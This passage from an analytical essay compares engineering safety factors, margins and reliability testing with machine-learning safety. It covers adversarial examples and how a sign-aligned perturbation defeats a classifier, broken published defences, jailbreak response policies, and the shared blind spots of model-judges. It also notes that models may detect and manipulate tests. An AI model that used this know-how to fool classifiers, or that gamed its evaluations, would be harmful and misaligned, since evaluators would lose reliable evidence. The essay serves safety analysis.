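In one respect the developers' 3.2 percent is the better number, since Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the shape of the distributions. Buildings are nevertheless very safe. In Britain in the early 1970s, structural failures killed about 14 people a year, half of them during construction. Thoft-Christensen's explanation is that code writers mostly wrote down practice that experience had shown to be satisfactory. When they later introduced target failure probabilities, they commonly calculated the average for parts designed under the old code and adopted it for the new one. Engineers can then use β to make a new type of beam about as safe as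 the old types, without believing that exactly 7 in 100,000 will fail.

### Variation and ignorance

Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation in the world, such as the difference between one year's worst storm and the next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing which probability distribution the storms follow. An uncertainty can change from aleatory to epistemic. Thoft-Christensen describes the strength of steel as variable while the engineer is designing a structure. Once the structure is built, its steel has one definite strength, but the engineer doesn't know it. Testing the finished structure could reduce that uncertainty, but no test can reduce the variation in next year's wind.

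The structural engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory depends on the model someone is using. They call it epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. They also explained why the choice matters in practice. Suppose each of ten bridges has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse. If that chance comes from separate variations in each bridge's steel, there is practically no chance that all ten will collapse. If it comes from doubt about a formula the designers used for every bridge, the chance that all ten will collapse is also 1 in 1,000.

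This problem is severe in machine learning because every customer gets an exact copy of the model. A blind spot in a sepsis model is present in hundreds of hospitals on the same day, whereas a bad batch of steel goes into a few buildings.

Vrouwenvelder says that a failure probability cannot be read as a frequency when so much information is missing, so structural engineers treat it as a degree of belief. This lets them combine both kinds of uncertainty in one number and revise it after an inspector checks for cracks. Varshney and Alemzadeh keep the two kinds apart because developers may have no basis for assigning a probability to the unexpected. Combining them suits an engineer who needs a single number to decide how much steel to buy, while separating them helps someone deciding whether to trust that number see how much of it rests on judgment. The 2 percent from a test set includes no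 such judgment, so it leaves out the uncertainty that matters most in a new hospital.

### What statisticians think of their own assumptions

In a 2001 paper, the statistician Leo Breiman divided his profession into "two cultures." Members of the first, by his estimate 98 percent of statisticians, begin by assuming a formula for how nature produced the data. They might assume that pay equals a fixed sum, plus a fixed amount for each year of schooling, plus random error, and then estimate the two amounts. Breiman complained that the resulting conclusions are about the formula, and may have little to do with nature if the formula is wrong. Standard checks often fail to reveal that it is wrong, and several quite different formulas may fit the same data equally well. Members of the other culture, which includes most of machine learning, treat nature's process as unknown and look for any procedure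 that predicts well on data they have held back.

Breiman wanted statisticians to join the second culture, at least for some problems. He acknowledged that its theory makes one assumption, that the data are i.i.d. David Cox, a leading British statistician, objected in a published comment that people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data, such as the future course of a new epidemic. He argued that such predictions are very tentative without some understanding of the process. Cox's objection describes what happened to the weather model whose training data contained no strong storms. Breiman's objection is also fair, since a wrong formula gives only the appearance of understanding.

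David Freedman, a colleague of Breiman's at Berkeley, spent much of his career criticising regression, the fitting of formulas like the one for pay. He thought social scientists rarely had grounds for its assumptions and that better technique could not make up for this. Late in life he showed that checks on a model have little power unless the checker already has a fairly narrow idea of what might be wrong. For example, nobody can test from the data alone whether observations are independent if they might depend on one another in any way at all. A test can look for a particular pattern, such as neighbours who resemble each other, but data with some other pattern will pass. The same limit applies to the assumption in machine learning that data are i.i.d. Breiman's culture makes fewer assumptions, but its practitioners cannot check this remaining one by examining the test set.

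Freedman's remedy was what he called shoe leather, and his favourite example was John Snow's study of cholera in London. During the epidemic of 1854, two companies supplied water to the same streets, and one had recently moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. Snow went door to door to find out which company supplied the houses where people had died. He counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses for the company that still took its water from the dirty stretch and 37 for the other. His arithmetic was simple, but it was convincing because he had also found out how people came to have one supplier or the other. That gave him good reason, independent of the death counts, to think that the two groups were otherwise alike.

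### Where engineers get their support

Engineers have several sources of outside support that developers often lack. Agrell, Hafver and colleagues at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, illustrate one of them in *AI + Safety* (2018) by asking how far a golf drive would travel on the Moon. Records of a million drives on Earth don't contain the answer. Physics does. The Moon has no air to slow or lift the ball, so the distance is

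d = v² sin(2θ)/g

where v is the ball's speed, θ the angle at which it leaves the tee and g the Moon's gravity. A professional's drive, at 75 metres per second and 11 degrees, would go about 1.3 kilometres. This also rests on assumptions, but other people have checked them separately, by measuring the Moon's gravity and establishing that it has no atmosphere to speak of. Agrell and colleagues conclude that engineers should use data where it is plentiful and physical knowledge for rare disasters, on which data is, "thankfully, scarce". The record heat forecasts are a reminder that correct equations can still give worse predictions than a learned model, so the physics has to cover the things that matter.

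Material tests and production controls help to make an assumption true as well as check it. A steelmaker tests samples from each batch and doesn't sell batches that fall short, so the strength of the steel that reaches the building site resembles the distribution in the engineer's calculation. A highway authority posts a weight limit on a bridge and can fine the driver of an overweight lorry. Thoft-Christensen thinks that such control measures affect safety at least as much as the numbers used in the design.

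Some users of machine learning have this kind of control. A factory that sorts bottles with a camera can fix the lighting, the distance and the type of bottle, and can stop the line when it introduces a new one. A hospital that tests the sepsis model on its own patients before switching on the alarm is like a builder who surveys the ground. A company that runs a general chatbot has much less control, because the product is meant to let people type anything, and some of them try to make it fail. Structural engineers face the same problem with deliberate attacks, which Vrouwenvelder calls extremely difficult to model, since the attacker is trying to find a load greater than the strength. He sets attacks aside, but a chatbot's developers can't, because attacks are part of its ordinary use.

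Engineers also sometimes have to work beyond the conditions their tests cover. Soil isn't manufactured to a specification, and boreholes sample only a tiny fraction of it. In 1913, a huge new grain elevator at Transcona, near Winnipeg, sank and tilted almost 27 degrees within about a day while workers were filling it for the first time. The builders had tested the soil by loading small plates at the depth of the foundations, and it had held. But a wide foundation presses on much deeper soil than a small plate does, and the tests had barely loaded a softer layer below the stiff clay. This was effectively a distribution shift, because the test results were accurate for the shallow soil but the building's weight also rested on the deeper layer.

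Hydrologists make something close to the i.i.d. assumption when they estimate the "100-year flood", the one with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded each year. A 40-year record has about a two-in-three chance of containing no flood that large, so they extrapolate from smaller ones. They have also traditionally assumed that the river's behaviour is not changing. In 2008 Christopher Milly and other hydrologists and climate scientists declared in *Science* that this assumption, called stationarity, no longer held because people had altered both the rivers and the climate. In 2003 Freedman and Philip Stark had made a related complaint about an earthquake forecast. Government scientists had put the chance of a large earthquake near San Francisco before 2030 at 70 percent, give or take 10 points, and Freedman and Stark could not find a clear meaning for either figure.

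A new design can fail in a way that nobody included in the calculations. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge treated the wind as a steady sideways push, and by their calculations the bridge could withstand a much stronger wind than the one that destroyed it in November 1940, four months after it opened. Its unusually slender deck began to twist, and the moving deck drew more energy from the wind with each cycle. An engineer could have computed a high β for the sideways push, but it would not have covered the twisting. Thoft-Christensen writes that nobody can prevent failures that come from the ignorance of the whole profession, and that there will be more of them. Engineers therefore try to design structures so that damage to one part, whatever its cause, doesn't bring down the rest. This doesn't require estimating probabilities, and developers can do the same by limiting what a model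 can damage.

How well the distributions are known varies within both engineering and machine learning, so critics are wrong to say that engineers know theirs and developers don't. For an ordinary steel frame, engineers know from physics which quantities matter, keep most of them within limits through tests and quality control, and have found the worst omissions through long experience. They have less to rely on when designing a foundation on poorly surveyed clay, and developers of a model that checks camera images from a bottling line may have more than they do in that case. Developers of general-purpose language models have very little, and they know of no equivalent to load and strength that they could use to identify which differences between a test and real use are dangerous.

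### Comparing the forecasts

Researchers could measure this difference. Before a model is used at a new site, its developers would publish a range that they are 95 percent confident will contain its error rate there, and outsiders would later measure the rate. If the developers' assumptions were sound, about 95 ranges in 100 would contain the measured value. Geotechnical engineers already hold contests to predict how a pile or a trial embankment will behave under load. Researchers could score the contestants' ranges in the same way, along with ranges from engineers predicting the strength of standard steel parts.

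Most people would expect the predictions about steel to be the most accurate. The more interesting comparisons are between soils and machine learning, and between models whose users control the inputs and models whose users do not. If predictions about the bottling camera were as accurate as those about steel, and predictions about the chatbot were much less accurate than those about soils, then control over inputs and physical knowledge would explain the gap, and learning from data would explain little of it. If even the camera developers' predictions were often wrong, the cause would be something about learned models themselves.

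The people who will rely on the model would have to define what counts as an error before the contest begins. Otherwise, the developers could succeed by answering a different question, as Epic first did. The contest would also provide little evidence about the rarest failures, since testing at a few hundred sites cannot reveal an event that happens once in a million cases.

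## Safety factors and safety margins

Structural engineers know that their calculations leave things out, so they make structures stronger than the calculations require. They state this extra strength as a safety factor or a safety margin. The margin is the load at which a part fails minus its design load. AI developers and regulators also write about safety margins and buffers. Some of these have the features that make an engineer's margin work, but others have little in common with it except the name.

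### Room for five kinds of mistake

If a steel rod has to hold 10 tonnes, a designer using a safety factor of 2 chooses a rod that should fail only at 20 tonnes, which leaves a margin of 10 tonnes. In *Safe Design* (2006), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists five sources of failure that engineers want a safety factor to cover. The table shows what happens to the rod if all five occur together in a mild form.

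| Source of failure | What happens | Load (tonnes) | Strength (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything goes to plan | 10 | 20 |
| Higher load | The rod carries 20 percent more than planned | 12 | 20 |
| Weaker material | The steel is 10 percent weaker | 12 | 18 |
| Imperfect theory | The true strength is 10 percent below the formula's | 12 | 16.2 |
| Unknown mechanism | Something nobody thought of costs another 10 percent | 12 | 14.6 |
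| Human error | The builder fits a 30 mm rod, not a 32 mm one | 12 | 12.8 |

The rod barely holds. With a factor of 1.5, its final strength would have been 9.6 tonnes and it would have broken. The designer didn't need to know which of the five would occur or how likely each was.

The right size for the factor depends on how much can go wrong and on the drawbacks of extra strength. An old engineering manual, the *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook*, suggested 5 for steel in a building without heavy machinery and 15 for steel in a rolling mill. It gave 6 and 25 for cast iron, which is brittle, in the same two uses. Aircraft designers normally use only 1.5, because a wing built to the manual's numbers would be far too heavy. They rely more on testing and inspection.

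A safety margin has to cover errors in the assumptions behind a calculation, however precise the arithmetic is. This is why engineers calculate loads to within 0.01 percent and then add a margin of 50 to 100 percent, a practice that *A history of the safety factors* (2011) calls strange. According to Teichgraeber, Köhler and Straub (2021), the building codes that appeared from the late nineteenth century used one overall factor, while today's codes mostly use separate "partial" factors. The main European standard, for example, usually multiplies a building's own weight by 1.35 and the weight of its occupants and furniture by 1.5, because designers know the building's own weight more exactly.

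### Dangers without a probability

Engineers could instead calculate the chance of failure, as they do with the reliability index, and add steel until that chance is small enough. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both this method and safety factors. Calculated probabilities help engineers set priorities and judge the effect of a safety measure. But in most applications too much is uncertain for the result to be an objective probability of failure, and some dangers have no meaningful probability. Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable against those dangers.

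Hansson gave the reasons in his earlier paper. Loads and materials vary, so an engineer with enough data could describe them by probabilities, although there is usually too little data on extreme values. The other three sources of failure are mistakes in the theory or in how people apply it, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, because if the calculation is wrong, the result may be a disaster.

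A statistician who treats probability as a degree of belief has a reply. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is 1 in a million. She thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious error, and that in this case the ship has a 1 in 10 chance of sinking. The overall chance is then

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0001

This is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, so a probabilistic argument can also justify the lifeboats. But her two guesses account for nearly all of the 1 in 10,000. She has expressed the engineer's caution as a number without learning anything new about the ship. Clausen and Cantwell's *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* is similarly modest about safety factors, treating them as methods for deciding with incomplete data and not as a test of whether the decision is right.

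A safety factor helps against an unknown failure mechanism only if extra strength resists that mechanism. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had plenty of strength against a sideways push, but the wind twisted it apart. This is a reason to add separate barriers as well. Sweden plans to put nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them in deep rock, so that the clay may still hold the waste if the copper fails for an unforeseen reason.

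### What a margin presupposes

A safety margin requires a measurable load and some knowledge of how that load relates to failure, at least that less of it is safer. The limit has to come from theory or from testing things until they fail, because the absence of failures so far does not show where the limit is.

People can meet these conditions with little theory. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes a rule that two American toxicologists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed in 1954. Regulators take a dose of a food additive that did not harm laboratory animals and divide it by 100 to get the acceptable dose for people. They now usually explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by a factor of 10 for differences among people. Nobody knows exactly how much this lowers the risk, because nobody knows how dose relates to harm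 at very low doses. But people can measure the dose, a smaller dose is normally safer, and experimenters can raise the dose until the animals fall ill.

Even a large safety factor fails if the limit comes from the wrong experiment. The volunteers in the London antibody trial were harmed by one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals.

### The Challenger seals

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections, and rubber rings sealed the joints against hot gas. On several flights, the gas eroded a ring or leaked past it. Then, in January 1986, a joint on *Challenger* leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission that investigated the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman explains how NASA officials had persuaded themselves that the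 seals were safe.

On a flight a year earlier, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius. Officials concluded that there was "a safety factor of three".

Feynman replied that there was no safety factor. Engineers may build a bridge to carry three times the expected load, to allow for overloading and flaws in the material. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, because the beam should not have cracked at all. The bridge does not have a safety factor of three just because the beam did not break. The designers of the booster had not meant the rings to erode either, and nobody understood why some eroded more than others, so the next one could erode much further.

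The seals did not meet the conditions for a margin. The load was a jet of hot gas whose strength depended on holes that formed in the joint's putty, so nobody could predict it. Officials had a formula for the erosion, but its authors had partly fitted it to data on a similar material. It made the erosion proportional to the 0.58 power of the heat, and the measured erosion was sometimes twice what the formula gave. If the next flight had delivered twice the heat, the formula would have predicted 2^0.58, or about 1.5, times the erosion. With a twofold error on top, the depth as a fraction of the radius would have been

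1/3 × 1.5 × 2 = 1

which uses up the whole factor.

The limit came from an experiment that tested only one way a ring could fail, by eroding through. Gas had blown past some rings, which showed that a ring could fail without eroding through. The morning of the accident was unusually cold, and the commission found that cold rubber was slow to spring back and close the gap, a danger that measuring the depth of old erosion would not have revealed.

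A cracked part can still have a safety margin, and Feynman's comparison does not imply otherwise. Airlines safely fly aircraft with small cracks because engineers have measured how fast cracks grow in the metal and inspectors check the parts often enough to catch them. Feynman mentions that the US Federal Aviation Administration was considering a rule like this for engines. It would have applied only where engineers had tested the material thoroughly and used known models within the range of experience, which they had not done for the shuttle.

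Feynman's other example shows how people can use up a margin gradually. NASA seems to have begun with a rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice as long as the engine it was certifying. Later it applied the rule to parts. Engineers then found cracks in the blades of a turbine that pumps fuel, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The new rule limited each blade to 1,375 seconds. The last inspection without cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, and some later tests produced cracks at 1,150, so a blade could crack before it reached its limit. Finally, officials stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had failed. He granted that the blades might be safe to fly with cracks, but asked how anyone knew that the cracks always grew slowly enough.

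### A reserve against the wrong data

In machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose a reserve against distribution shift. They use θ for whatever is unknown about how the data in use will differ from the training data. R(h, θ) is the expected loss of model h for a given θ, and R*(θ) is the loss of the best model the developers could have chosen if they had known θ. The developers look for a model that keeps one of these two quantities small:

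max_θ R(h, θ)/R*(θ)  or  max_θ [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

The first is meant to correspond to a safety factor and the second to a safety margin. Suppose a hospital expects that between 5 and 20 percent of its patients will have an unusual form of a disease. Model A misdiagnoses 1 percent of ordinary patients and 30 percent of unusual ones, while model B misdiagnoses 3 percent and 10 percent. If these are the only two models available, the calculation gives:

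| | Error if 5% are unusual | Error if 20% are unusual | Largest ratio | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.45% | 6.8% | 1.55 | 2.4 points |
| Model B | 3.35% | 4.4% | 1.37 | 0.9 points |

The hospital should choose model B by either measure, although A is better if unusual patients are rare. This is a sensible way to choose because the hospital can measure the load, which is the share of unusual patients, and knows how it affects the errors. The range from 5 to 20 percent has to come from somewhere else, such as the hospital's records. The reserve also covers only what somebody included in θ, so it does not protect against a disease that nobody listed.

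The ratio is also not a safety factor in the engineering sense, because it compares the model with the best available model and not with a point of failure. If the best available model misdiagnoses 40 percent of patients, its ratio is still 1, the best possible. Varshney and Alemzadeh's other example has the same problem. They would limit the risk of harm to a protected group, such as a racial minority, to 5/4 of the risk to everyone else, but a model that often harms both groups can meet that limit. To get a real margin, the hospital has to set a maximum error rate. If that is 6 percent, model B has a margin of 1.6 points in the worst case, and model A has none.

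### The gap between training and the road

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes the safety margin of a learned model as the difference between its performance on the training data and in the open world. An engineer's safety margin is spare strength, so a larger one is better, whereas this margin is lost performance and should be small. It also doesn't show how close a car is to being dangerous. A car that detects 80 percent of pedestrians both in training and on the road has no gap, but it is much worse than a car that detects 99 percent in training and 95 percent on the road, a gap of 4 points.

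Developers could still build a margin from this gap. USENIX's *ROC Part 3*, a slide from a 2002 talk on making computers dependable, compares the availability that sellers claimed with what customers got. Sellers claimed 99.999 percent, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Customers got 99 to 99.9 percent, or roughly three and a half days to nine hours. The speaker suggested copying civil engineers' "margin of ignorance" and designing for one or two more nines than the seller promises.

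A carmaker could do the same by recording how much worse its earlier models performed on the road than in tests. If the largest drop was 4 percentage points and the car has to detect 95 percent of pedestrians to be acceptably safe, the carmaker should require at least 99 percent in tests, plus a margin for drops larger than any seen so far. The earlier drops would have to be measured on roads like those the new car will use, and someone would have to justify the 95 percent threshold.

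### An opponent who searches

Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues classify deliberate attacks as a security problem, not a safety problem. Hansson describes a similar division for bridges, whose designers are responsible for a collapse but usually not for people who throw things at passing ships. The division works less well for learned models, because attackers can exploit a weakness that ordinary use would rarely reveal.

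An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In a well-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly and a classifier labelled it a gibbon. A simplified classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of the n numbers in a photograph by a weight of either +w or −w, adds the results, and answers according to whether the total exceeds some threshold. Somebody who knows the weights can raise every number that has a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lower all the others by ε. Every change then pushes the total in the same direction, and together they move it by

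n × ε × w

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically move the total by only √n × ε × w. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, so deliberate changes have about 388 times the effect of random ones. A neural network is more complicated than a sum but often behaves much like one when the changes are small.

An engineer can make a bridge safer by making it stronger because strong gales are rarer than weak ones, and the wind doesn't depend on where the bridge is weakest. An attacker, however, looks for the weakest point. The simplified classifier might withstand random noise a hundred times stronger than any it will encounter, yet deliberate changes no larger than the ordinary noise could still defeat it.

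Developers also can't find the limit by observing that known attacks have failed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. They broke six completely and a seventh partly, and these seven had survived until then only because nobody had attacked them in the right way.

### A radius with a proof

Randomised smoothing provides a limit that holds against every attack up to a certain size, including attacks nobody has invented. The program makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. It then classifies all the copies and gives the most common answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. If somebody changes the picture by a distance r (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the noisy copies of the old and new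 pictures still overlap, so p can fall only so far. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a proof that it is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, turning a chance back into a value of z. The answer can't change as long as this quantity is above one half, so it is safe from any change smaller than the certified radius

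R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. A change of size 0.5 would at worst lower p to 0.91.

This is a true margin. Anyone can measure the distance, the theorem relates it to failure, and the limit doesn't depend on past luck. The program has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, but it can keep the chance of an overestimate as low as the user wants. If a buyer requires resistance to changes of up to 0.5, this picture has a safety factor of about 2.3.

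The weakness is in how the load is defined. If each color value runs from 0 for dark to 1 for bright, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or 1.73. That is outside the certified radius of 1.16, although it wouldn't mislead anyone. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over the whole photograph would shift each value by less than one of the 256 brightness levels that an ordinary image file can record. A sticker on a road sign is usually a far larger change. The proof also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it was correct.

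Developers can't simply increase σ to get a larger radius, because stronger noise obscures the picture and lowers p. Cohen and his colleagues could guarantee a correct answer against changes of up to 0.5 for only 49 percent of the ImageNet photographs.

This method is harder to apply to a language model's prompts. An attacker may rewrite a whole request or invent a story that makes it look innocent. Nobody knows of a measure of distance between prompts under which such attacks are small changes and small changes have a limited effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers would need such a measure to certify a useful radius for a chatbot.

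### Counting the attacker's effort

Security engineers often measure a margin by the work an attacker has to do. They first decide who the attacker is, and usually assume the attacker knows the design. Testing laboratories rate some safes by how many minutes of work a skilled team with specified tools needs to open them. If a safe resists the team for 30 minutes and the guards arrive within 10, the owner has a margin of 20 minutes.

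Cryptographers measure security by the number of calculations an attack would take. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so an attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles that time. Someone might still find a faster method of attack, so cryptographers publish their methods and let others try to break them for years before relying on them.

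AI policies have adopted the first step, naming the attacker. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) state which attackers they mean to protect their models from. Anthropic (2023) set out to make its more dangerous future models hard for criminals to steal and expensive for states to steal. It also planned maximum response times for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). These time limits serve the same purpose as the guards' 10 minutes.

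In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to improve its own testers until they are better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. This would at least compare its defence with real attackers, but Anthropic says it cannot offer guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers".

Anthropic could turn this into a margin by measuring how many hours skilled attackers need to get a forbidden answer and how many hours its staff need to notice and stop them. The comparison with safes is limited, though, because a burglar needs another 30 minutes for the next safe, whereas anyone can copy a published jailbreak.

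### Buffers below dangerous capabilities

AI companies also try to keep their models some distance below the levels of ability they consider dangerous, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under the policy, the company would test for warning signs before a model reached the next level, and would pause training if its safeguards were not ready. In 2024 Google DeepMind promised tests that would give "an adequate safety buffer" before a model reached what it calls a critical capability level.

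A reader commenting on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* tentatively interprets Anthropic's early buffer as at least sixfold in "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Such a buffer looks like a safety factor. For example, if a company tested after every fourfold increase, a model just below the warning threshold at one test could not reach the dangerous level before the next.

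However, the danger comes from what a model can do, so the load that matters is capability, not computation. Single skills can appear suddenly as models grow, so a sixfold buffer might be more than enough for one skill and far too small for another. People can also get more out of a finished model with better instructions or tools. Anthropic tried to allow for this by counting anything a model could do after further work that cost less than 1 percent as much as its training.

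Nobody knows how capable a model can be before it becomes dangerous. Engineers find a beam's limit by loading beams until they break, but nobody wants to find a model's limit by causing a disaster. Anthropic pointed out that the highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist, while its own higher safety levels described systems that nobody had built. It now adds that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, a problem engineers don't have when they test beams.

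The current policies still do not set a numerical margin. Anthropic's 2026 policy describes most thresholds in words, and the company says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed them. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. The policy gives a number for one threshold, treating a doubling in the speed of AI progress as a sign that AI has taken over much of AI research. But this number describes the danger itself, not a safe distance from it, and Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before its models reach critical levels, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" capability levels in some fields.

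Competition also creates pressure to shrink these reserves. Anthropic no longer commits to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development. Hansson's encyclopedia entry describes a similar trade-off in trees, where one with a large reserve of strength withstands storms better but may lose the competition for light to a taller, weaker neighbour.

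The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that somebody gets around. This is a good list, much like Hansson's five sources of failure, but the code doesn't give a number or a unit for the margin. The *Safety security framework*, a template for companies that follow the code, mentions only "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty". An early warning is still worth having, but the margin shares only its name with an engineering safety margin as long as nobody can say how much warning it gives.

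Developers would first need a scale that relates test scores to harm. They could get one from trials in which volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, some with a model's help and some without. Suppose the trials showed that models begin to give real help at a score of 60 percent on a test. The developers would then need a record of past surprises, and the code already mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If scores had risen by at most 12 points between rounds of testing, and users had later raised a model's score by at most 8 points over its testers' result, a limit of 40 percent would just cover both. A careful company would set it lower, in case the next surprise is larger. It would also have to publish the limit in advance and keep to it when a finished model scores 43 percent, because the company will then have the same kind of reason to move the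 limit that NASA had with its turbine blades.

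## Testing, service experience and safety cases

Passengers board airliners because crashes hardly ever happen, and AI developers might hope to earn trust in the same way, through a long record of use. Early aircraft had no such record. The sociologist John Downer, in *Book Review*, counts 51 fatal accidents to commercial aircraft in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, there would be more than 7,000 fatal accidents a year today.

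### What a clean record shows

Suppose a surgeon has performed 100 operations of one kind without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind doctors that the risk may still be well above zero. If each operation independently has a chance p of killing the patient, the chance of no deaths in n operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a record 5 percent of the time is the solution of

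(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The surgeon can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the risk is at most about 3 percent.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants each safety-critical system on an airliner to fail less than once in a billion hours of flight. By the same rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

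The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that just meets it still has about a one in ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), calculates how long testers would wait to see such a system fail. If it fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion, 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

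Littlewood and Strigini also ask what somebody with no prior opinion of a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about one chance in a million of running a billion. Any greater confidence must come from something other than the test.

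### Trying to get by with less testing

Engineers could fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward, but the improvement slows down. Littlewood and Strigini show this with records from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be sure that it hasn't is to run another long test.

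Engineers can also install a backup. If two systems each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 100 million. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that aviation regulators depend on this multiplication because it gives them figures that no laboratory test could. But the result is too low if a single cause can disable both systems. In 1982 a British Airways 747 temporarily lost all four engines when it flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean. Instructors had taught pilots to treat any sign of a quadruple engine failure as a faulty instrument. In 1996 the two guidance computers of the Ariane 5 rocket, which ran identical software, shut down within milliseconds of each other.

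Having separate teams write backup software improves reliability less than it would if their programs failed independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Tests can also miss this dependence. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

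AI developers face the same difficulty when they have one language model check another's work. A second copy of the same model can fail in the same way as the first, as Ariane's second computer did. A model from another company is a better checker, but Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

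A developer might instead appeal to its own history. If a company has released ten models and none has caused a disaster, the eleventh should be fine too. Littlewood and Strigini put a number on this kind of argument. Somebody who starts out with no opinion of a method, and sees it succeed n times out of n, should give it a chance of

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

of succeeding again. After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. They consider even this optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

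Testing a program faster than it runs in service sometimes works. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program makes one decision a month, and a tester can check a decision in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough to demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion ten-hour missions. A flight computer that makes ten decisions a second would need more than a million years of testing. Developers can also test many copies of a model at once, so reliability is easier to demonstrate for models that make rare, separate decisions.

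Someone or something must still judge whether each decision was right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 20-year retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt is now about the test equipment and whatever judges the answers. For language models, the judge is often another language model. If that judge always misses one kind of harmful answer, a billion passed tests give no information about how often the tested model produces it.

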